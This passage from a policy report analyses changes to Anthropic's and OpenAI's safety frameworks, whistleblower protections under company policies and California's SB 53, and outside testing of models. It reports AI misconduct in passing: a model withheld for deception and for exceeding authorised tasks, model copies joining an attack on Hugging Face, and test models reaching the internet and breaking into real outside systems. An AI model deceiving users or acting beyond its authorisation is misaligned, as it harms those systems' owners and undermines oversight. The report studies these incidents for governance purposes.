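He also thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for biological weapons work. This effort needed help from many departments with other priorities, including the teams that ran its products and handled customer complaints about blocked requests. By contrast, staff could not turn a demand for near-perfect security into a realistic plan.

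Karnofsky says that a pause was never a core aim of such policies. He expects that, in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He accepts that pausing alone might be right one day, but doubts that anyone can write down the right conditions in advance.

### What people had relied on

Critics of the change say Anthropic's staff had described the RSP to them very differently. Some remember employees repeatedly saying it would bind the company, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. These critics expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise that made those tests binding. They believe people relied on that promise when choosing jobs and deciding how far to trust the company.

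They also argue that a promise has no value if the company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. The old policy appeared to specify when Anthropic would pause, but Anthropic's leaders would have changed the policy if they no longer thought a pause was a good idea when the time came.

Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, and that he had discussed exceptions for reckless rivals since 2023. But he makes a large concession in wishing the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. If an exception is in a footnote, most people will reasonably believe the main text, and Anthropic did little to correct them. The collective-action problem was also foreseeable in 2023. Karnofsky's arguments are good reasons not to have made the promise in that form, but they don't excuse letting people rely on it for more than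 two years.

Another objection is that if a developer moves as fast as its least careful rival, it is hard to see how it is still the careful one. Anthropic's argument assumes that the world is better off with a careful developer at the frontier. Anthropic can answer that it keeps its existing protections, publishes more than most developers and does more safety research. The dispute is mainly about how much those differences matter, and the collective-action argument gets weaker as they shrink.

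GovAI's analysts started out on the critics' side and moved toward Anthropic's. They compared three things the company could have done if it could not meet its own standards:

- It could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

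They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not fulfil. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they valued the new information about models that Anthropic uses only internally.

They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly, visible signal of danger, and a paragraph in a Risk Report will not get the same attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They also argued that if, as Anthropic reasons, only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it. They listed promises Anthropic could have made without depending on rivals, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for models above a certain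 level of ability.

GovAI's position is persuasive on honesty, but it doesn't settle whether the new system will work as well as the old one. The best evidence that the RSP changed Anthropic's behavior is the company's work on jailbreaks, which staff did under the threat of a delayed model, and the Roadmap contains no such threat. Karnofsky is optimistic about the Roadmap but treats its effectiveness as an open question.

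### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic has retained a few promises to delay, but they now depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the rate of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
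| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or beats their overall level of protection |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

These promises don't cover the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic would also need good information about its rivals' unreleased models and private safety work, which it acknowledges it often won't have. Karnofsky sees these clauses mainly as a statement of intent.

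In a close race, Anthropic can justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. If it has found that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its models with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

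OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced its revised framework. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's.

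The duty to announce the change is valuable because outsiders would know that OpenAI had lowered its standards and why. The last condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival, is weaker than it sounds. If the rival releases a dangerous model with almost no protections, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition.

The condition on overall risk could also fail, because small increases add up. Suppose ten developers loosen their safeguards one after another, and each adds 5% to the risk that already exists. Each could argue that its own contribution was small, yet together they would raise the risk by 63%. A limit on the total would prevent this, but neither company has set one.

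OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in its normal review of safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this. A company that wanted to avoid attention could let a careless rival influence its ordinary decisions instead of formally lowering its requirements.

### OpenAI's two rewrites

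OpenAI's April 2025 framework revised an earlier version, tightening some rules and loosening others. It introduced formal reports on safeguards and clearer criteria for which dangers to track. It also removed persuasion, which includes political manipulation, because OpenAI said the problem needs society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its list of Research Categories, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It also split up its old model autonomy category, keeping thresholds for AI self-improvement but dropping them for long-range autonomy. The loss of those thresholds later mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

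OpenAI announced the second rewrite on August 18, 2026, and explained it only briefly, saying it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. The new version is supposed to combine monitoring, alignment and security, and to apply them during training as well as deployment. That would fix a weakness in the existing framework, which contains relatively little about models in development unless they reach Critical.

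The new text does not appear to have come out by early December. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, but it was still working on its own rules for this. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research through public release.

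A company can also benefit from changing its rules too slowly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before making a planned update to its rules for Critical models, so it could decide for itself which safeguards were good enough. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented this model as probably the beginning of artificial general intelligence.

The people who apply the rules can change too. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity,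 and OpenAI described this as streamlining ahead of a stock market listing.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for each area of risk all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. The two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement, including that different leaders handle different risks, but disagree about whether a team still exists in any meaningful sense. Having one person in charge of all the leaders could preserve an overall view of a model's risks, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

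OpenAI did not have to amend its framework to make this change, because the 2025 text assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, but none to a preparedness team by name. A company can therefore weaken or strengthen how it carries out its framework without changing the text.

### Do companies accept real costs?

The best recent evidence that companies follow their safety rules even when they become costly comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the company had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were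 slowing its releases.

This was a real sacrifice in a competitive market, and it came soon after OpenAI had paused some of its training. But the sacrifice was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been very damaging.

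It is also hard to credit the Preparedness Framework with this decision, because the framework sets no minimum score for alignment. OpenAI apparently applied a stricter internal standard than its published one. That reflects well on the people who made the decision, but OpenAI could lower the internal standard without having to amend anything or tell anyone.

Changing its written promise has hurt Anthropic's reputation. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited its February decision to drop the pause commitment. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the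 signers. The organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (November 2026).

The statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but weak evidence about how dangerous its models are. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and probably had very different reasons for signing. Dropping the pause commitment also did not remove any of Anthropic's existing safeguards.

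The two cases suggest that written promises are a poor guide to a company's conduct in the short run. OpenAI kept an instruction in its framework to halt development and interpreted it leniently, yet it held back a model when no written threshold required it to. Anthropic deleted its promise to pause but kept its protections. Written promises matter more when a company's leaders and its critics disagree about what is safe, because the critics can hold the company to something specific. By deleting its promise, Anthropic left its critics with less to hold it to in such a disagreement.

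### Learning or retreat?

A company may amend its safety framework because it has learned something, because it wants to back out of a promise, or both. The amendment and the published explanation may be the same in each case, but some kinds of evidence would help to tell these reasons apart.

Timing is the easiest to check. A change is more suspicious when the company would soon have to comply with the old rule. Both the insider amendment of May 2025 and the removal of the automated research threshold look suspicious by this measure, although Karnofsky had been working on version 3.0 for a year. Companies could avoid much of the suspicion by publishing looser rules several months ahead, or by applying them only to models they have not started testing.

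Another useful test is whether the reason for a change would still be convincing if the old rule had been cheap to follow. When Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves in 2024, it made a claim about risk, which outside experts can test. The case for version 3.0 is largely about cost and competition. Anthropic concluded that it could not afford to prevent theft by governments on its own, not that such theft had become less dangerous. That may be true, but the change is a retreat from the old standard, even if it was wise, and it would be clearer to describe it as a retreat.

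A company that changes its rules because it is learning should sometimes tighten them, even when this is expensive. Anthropic's record since February is mixed. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the power to request outside reviews, but it also settled an ambiguity in its research threshold by choosing the reading that is harder for a model to meet. OpenAI's planned rules for training would count as tightening if it publishes them in a form outsiders can check.

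Internal records would be the most revealing evidence. They would show who first proposed an amendment, whether staff had warned that the company would miss the old standard, and what the LTBT or the Safety Advisory Group advised. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to publish them. Karnofsky has written a private document about when Anthropic should pause alone, and may adapt it for publication. Even a nonbinding version would let outsiders compare it with what Anthropic does when one of those situations arises. OpenAI could similarly publish the alignment standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so that people would notice if a later model passed under a lower one.

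## What can employees do if they think the framework is being broken?

Employees often have information that outside critics lack. An engineer may know that testers skipped a step, that a published result looks better than the internal one, or that a colleague objected before the company relaxed a rule. An employee who thinks the company is breaking its framework can report it internally, go to a government agency, speak publicly or resign. Company policies and some laws protect whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger where they work), but mostly when the company has broken a clear rule. The protection is much weaker for an employee who thinks the company has misjudged an unclear rule.

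### Reporting a breach inside Anthropic

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises staff a way to report suspected breaches of it. Anthropic sets out four steps:

1. An employee submits a report, by name or anonymously.
2. The employee chooses who receives it. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.
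3. Anthropic investigates promptly, takes corrective action if the report turns out to be right, and keeps a record of what it found.
4. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation if they report a possible violation. In February 2026, it gave staff a way to ask about one informally, according to its update log. This should help employees who are unsure how to read a rule and don't want to accuse a colleague.

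Employees can only report what they know about, so they also need access to information. Anthropic shares its final Risk Reports unredacted with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with everyone who has regular clearance. These readers can compare the internal report with the public one and object if the company has cut something important.

The main weakness is that the RSO both receives complaints about compliance and decides what the policy means. An employee who thinks the RSO misread a threshold is therefore objecting to a decision the policy allows the RSO to make. The employee could send the report to another executive, or argue that it concerns the RSO's conduct and should reach the board. But Anthropic could reasonably answer that an honest interpretation isn't noncompliance.

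The February 2026 rewrite also left employees with less to report. For example, it is no longer a breach to go ahead at the higher capability levels without protection against theft by governments.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that helps employees of AI companies raise concerns, welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic was the first leading developer to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting system works. But the policy covers only breaches of the RSP, and Anthropic had not published its separate policies on other kinds of misconduct.

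### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, covers a wider range of problems and applies to contractors as well as employees. It divides reports into two types, with a different process for each.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Breaking a law; intentionally breaking a company policy on AI safety | Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework; gaps in launch processes; weak safeguards |
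| Who handles the report | An investigation team, often working with HR | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Updates | Acknowledgement within about 2 business days and news within 30 days | Notice when the review is over |

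An employee can submit either type anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. Compliance may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI lists a breach of its framework as a safety concern, so the reviewers mainly check how the company reached its decision, not whether the decision was right. Suppose an employee had complained in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the misalignment safeguards the framework seemed to require. Since the SAG had already considered the model's autonomy, Compliance could have closed the matter after finding that the right people had made an informed decision, even if those people had misread the rule.

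An OpenAI employee who thinks the company has broken its framework could argue that the breach also violates California's SB 53. Because OpenAI treats a violation of law as misconduct, the employee could argue that the breach deserves a formal investigation. OpenAI might disagree, but the argument would at least put the question to people whose job is to decide whether someone broke a rule.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the nonprofit AIWI, calls the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version, although it said it had started the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no way to appeal and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. It also doubted that employees could enforce the promise against retaliation in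 court. Most US technology companies employ people "at will," which means they can dismiss staff without giving a good reason.

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to assess because it has not published a whistleblowing policy of its own. Its staff fall under Google's general code of conduct, which provides reporting channels and prohibits retaliation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) explains. An employee who thinks Google DeepMind has misapplied its Frontier Safety Framework can use those channels, but outsiders can't tell who would judge the complaint or how.

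Most other developers appear to offer less. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave three of eight companies a score of 10 for explicitly protecting staff who report breaches of safety frameworks and commitments, and gave the other five zero. One of the three also got zero for protecting people who report that the company deceived outside evaluators or suppressed test results.

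### What changed after 2024

These policies are recent, and they exist partly because of a scandal at OpenAI. The company had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticize it. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong one, putting at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given Kokotajlo little protection.

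OpenAI had also recently fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough "because they focus on illegal activity" (CryptoSlate, *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*). Many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated, so a serious risk might not involve anything illegal.

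The signers wanted anonymous ways to reach company boards, regulators and independent organizations. They also asked companies to protect people who speak out after other procedures have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had opened the hotline two months earlier. A group of senators also asked OpenAI, in the *Letter to OpenAI* on Senator Schatz's website, whether it followed the same strict policies against retaliation that it required of its suppliers.

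In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic now promises in the RSP not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must allow people to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

These promises cover criticism, but staff still have to keep company secrets. A former employee may be free to say that Anthropic misjudged a threshold but not to publish the test results that would prove it. Readers then have to decide whether to believe the employee or the company without seeing the evidence.

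### Who does California law protect?

California already protected employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to fail to follow its published framework or to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so employees who report either are now protected too. SB 53 also protects a smaller group of employees who report serious dangers that aren't illegal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the two protections differ.

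| | Reporting a violation of law | Reporting a catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee whose contract falls under California law | Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents" |
| What they must reasonably believe | That the company has broken a law, including SB 53 | That a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety |
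| Whom they can tell | A government agency, a boss, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem |

A catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights if the theft leads to harm.

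In both cases, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the report is true, but is still protected if it turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for the safety staff in the right-hand column, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief the board every quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a concern can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps employees because companies rarely admit that they fired someone for speaking up.

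### An engineer disputes a threshold

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco builds customer billing software for a large AI developer. The company's framework requires stronger safeguards once AI doubles the rate of progress, which would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, as in Anthropic's example. Staff estimate the latest gain at 60-fold and conclude that the company is below the threshold. The engineer reads the internal report, thinks the staff underestimated improvements in training methods, and puts the gain at 90-fold. Does the law protect her if she reports this?

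An employee who thinks the company has broken its framework could first try to report it as a violation of SB 53. She doesn't need to prove that the company broke the law, but she does need a reasonable basis for thinking so. For example, if the framework tells staff to estimate the rate of progress and they made an honest estimate, they have probably complied, so her disagreement with their number would be weak evidence of a violation.

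It also matters which document the company misapplied. Anthropic states in the RSP that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so misapplying the RSP might not violate the document that California enforces. The engineer would have to check whether that document contains the same threshold.

An employee could also try to report a catastrophic danger, but only if she is among those responsible for critical safety incidents. A billing engineer probably isn't, although the definition is vague enough that a court might include an engineer who protects model weights. Even if she qualifies, a disputed estimate of research progress probably wouldn't count as a specific danger to more than 50 people.

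If no law was broken and no catastrophe was near, SB 53 would therefore probably not protect her report. But if she reasonably believed that the company had broken the law, the protection would apply even if a court later found that it had not.

| What the engineer reports | Is she likely to have protection under California law? |
|---|---|
| Staff estimated 60-fold, and she would have estimated 90-fold | Probably not |
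| The legally binding framework required an independent check of the estimate, and nobody did one | Yes, if she tells an eligible person or agency |
| Staff calculated 90-fold, but the company published 60-fold | Yes, as a materially false statement |
| The model could help someone kill hundreds of people, but the company has followed its framework | Only if her job makes her a covered employee |
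| Any of these, told to a journalist or an outside safety group | Not under SB 53 |

Her employer's policy might cover more than the law. OpenAI, for example, promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a good-faith safety concern, which would include a disagreement like hers. At Anthropic, she could start with an informal question about the threshold. She could also use AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. AIWI recommends talking to a lawyer before reporting anything serious, even internally.

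### Is SB 53 too narrow?

The Institute for Law & AI argues that too few people can report dangers and that a danger has to be too severe to qualify. A risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Deaths that occur separately might not count as a single incident. A cyberattack directed by a human doesn't qualify, however large it is. AI risks are also hard to quantify, so employees may not be able to tell whether a danger is serious enough, and cautious ones may stay silent.

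Some of these objections have reasonable answers. Before SB 53, California protected only reports of illegal conduct, so any protection for reporting legal but dangerous activity is an improvement. The employees SB 53 covers are also likely to be the best informed. Its reasonable-belief standard is fairly generous, since an employee doesn't have to wait until someone gets hurt.

The limit on who can report is harder to justify than the limit on what they can report. A law about catastrophes has to limit what it covers, but a software engineer who discovers a way to steal a dangerous model is just as useful a witness even if someone else is responsible for safety. The requirement of reasonable belief should already discourage reports from people who don't understand what they have seen. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection at all, although AI companies often hire contractors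 to test models for dangerous behavior.

The state's fine for retaliation is also very small, at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer under SB 53, takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. A lawsuit is a better deterrent, because a well-paid researcher could lose a lot of income and claim it as damages. But the researcher would have to find a lawyer and spend months or years fighting a former employer.

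A report may also not stop the company from releasing the model, even if the employee who made it is protected and keeps their job. The attorney general can act if the company breaks the law, but has no clear mandate to intervene when the danger is legal.

### Reporting in Europe and under federal law

OpenAI's policy has an EU appendix that extends protection to more people where EU whistleblower law requires it, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members. The appendix also covers good-faith reports when it is unclear how a law applies. That would help someone in the engineer's position if the disagreement was about a duty under EU law.

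EU law can also protect people who go to the press, which SB 53 does not explicitly do. The EU protection applies only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

The EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online channel for confidential reports in November 2025. From August 2026, EU protection against retaliation was due to cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. This helps staff at EU offices, such as those in Dublin or Paris, but most frontier models come from companies whose key staff work in the United States under American employment law.

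Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU, so staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, or in Zurich can't count on EU whistleblower law.

American employees outside California have less legal protection. Federal law protects whistleblowers in particular fields, such as finance, and has gaps even there. AIWI points to *Digital Realty*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that the main anti-retaliation rule for financial whistleblowers covers people only if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and not just to their employer.

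Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill part of this gap. It would protect people who report serious dangers that AI poses to public safety, even if no law has been broken. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to broaden the federal proposals. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

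### What happened to employees who spoke up in 2026

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cited The New York Times.

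If the account is accurate, a better hotline would not have helped, because the employees reached the right people with a warning that proved correct and the company went ahead anyway. Under OpenAI's policy, a reviewer could even have concluded that the process worked, because senior decision-makers heard the concern and made a choice.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, warning that the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

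The details are disputed. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an evaluation group OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and that the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another group that investigated the break-in. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

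Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a communication rule while trying to make OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It protects reports to outside authorities, such as regulators and Congress, but a nonprofit research group is not an authority. SB 53 would probably not protect messages to such a group either.

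The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right about the firings, but they could make other staff more guarded either way. Outside reviewers rely on employees to explain what happened and point out what is missing. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outside researchers may say as little as possible, even to reviewers the company invited. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating exactly what staff may tell an approved reviewer and through which channels.

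The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They set a deadline of November 13. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), AIWI's founder Karl Koch cited the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in such a position can prove the real reason they were fired, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions.

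Some people resigned to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all," and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). The speaker of New York's city council then invited Coxon to a hearing on AI safety bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

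Resignations like these can draw public attention to a danger, but they are a poor way to enforce a framework. Coxon and Robinson were mainly criticizing the direction of the industry, not reporting that a company had broken a particular rule. Someone who resigns also loses access to the documents that would show whether the company improves.

### Is it safer to report internally?

SEC figures cited by AIWI suggest that an internal report is not the safer choice many people assume it is. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported to their employer, but people who did so accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the agency had documented.

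The two figures describe different groups of people. If they described the same group, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation, but the real difference could be larger or smaller. Part of the reason may be that a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify, and an internal report often makes the person easier to identify. This is a particular problem on a small AI safety team, where only a few people may have seen a test result. SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who sent an anonymous report.

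Money adds to the pressure on AI company employees not to speak up. They often receive much of their pay as equity that they earn over several years, and they can lose the unearned part if they lose their jobs. OpenAI's retreat on non-disparagement agreements helped departing employees who already had equity, but it does less for a current employee with a large payout a year away. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identifies the combination of at-will employment and future payouts as a reason for OpenAI staff to stay quiet.

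AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. As an advocacy group, it probably hears more from worried employees than from satisfied ones, so this is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing the figures AIWI asks for: how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often people suffer retaliation and whether those who reported were satisfied. A high share of anonymous reports might mean that staff don't trust the company to protect them. No major AI company published such figures when AIWI began its campaign in 2025, according to *Call on AI Companies*.

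### When nobody has broken a rule

Many disputes over safety frameworks are about judgement. Reasonable people could disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards, or whether five worried employees out of 16 should have changed Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6. A company can't open a misconduct case every time an expert is overruled, and OpenAI is right that some safety concerns will end in good-faith disagreement.

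The vaguer a rule is, the more easily a company can excuse a breach as a difference of opinion, and the less protection an employee has for reporting it. Clearer thresholds would therefore help whistleblowers as well as outside critics. A written record of each important interpretation and the main objections to it would also help, because an employee could then show when a decision contradicts an earlier one.

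Employees also need their disagreement heard by someone who did not make the original decision. OpenAI's Compliance team can send a concern to the board's safety committee, but the employee can't require it to. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and a well-argued objection from staff might give it a reason to. The RSP does not list the Trust as a recipient of employees' reports, though Anthropic could add it without changing any of the policy's thresholds.

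## What do outside reviewers and auditors check, and how independent are they?

Employees who doubt a decision often can't show outsiders the evidence. An outside reviewer can see some of the same evidence without depending on the company for a salary, which should make it easier to disagree. But people use "review," "audit" and "independent testing" for at least four different jobs, and doing one well doesn't replace the others.

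| Kind of work | Question it answers | Access it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | The model, preferably without its safeguards and with its reasoning visible | Whether the company will interpret the results sensibly; anything about models it doesn't submit |
| Reviewing the risk argument | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | The unredacted argument, the data behind it, and staff who can answer questions | Whether the company holds other evidence that the reviewer didn't know to ask for |
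| Checking compliance | Did the company follow the steps it promised? | Records of tests, dates and approvals | Whether the decisions were right, or the rules good enough |
| Investigating an incident | What happened, and why? | Logs, the models involved and the people who ran them | How often similar things happen without anyone noticing |

### Testing a model before release

Outside testers give a company a second opinion on what its model can do, as Irregular and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company still decides what the results mean. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists third-party evaluations as evidence alongside its own tests and consultations with experts.

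Even a good test covers only the model that the company submits. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. About two weeks later, copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they made up only about 5% of the agents involved. Nearly all the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

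Companies also choose their testers. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. The two institutes do different kinds of work, so a review by the second doesn't replace testing by the first, even if the review is more thorough.

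Outside testing can also create risks. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving a test environment run by Irregular. In each, a model reached the internet and broke into an outside organization's real systems. Testers therefore need secure facilities as well as expertise.

### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

A reviewer of the company's risk argument checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has detailed rules for this review, although Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it.

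Anthropic must complete an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted."

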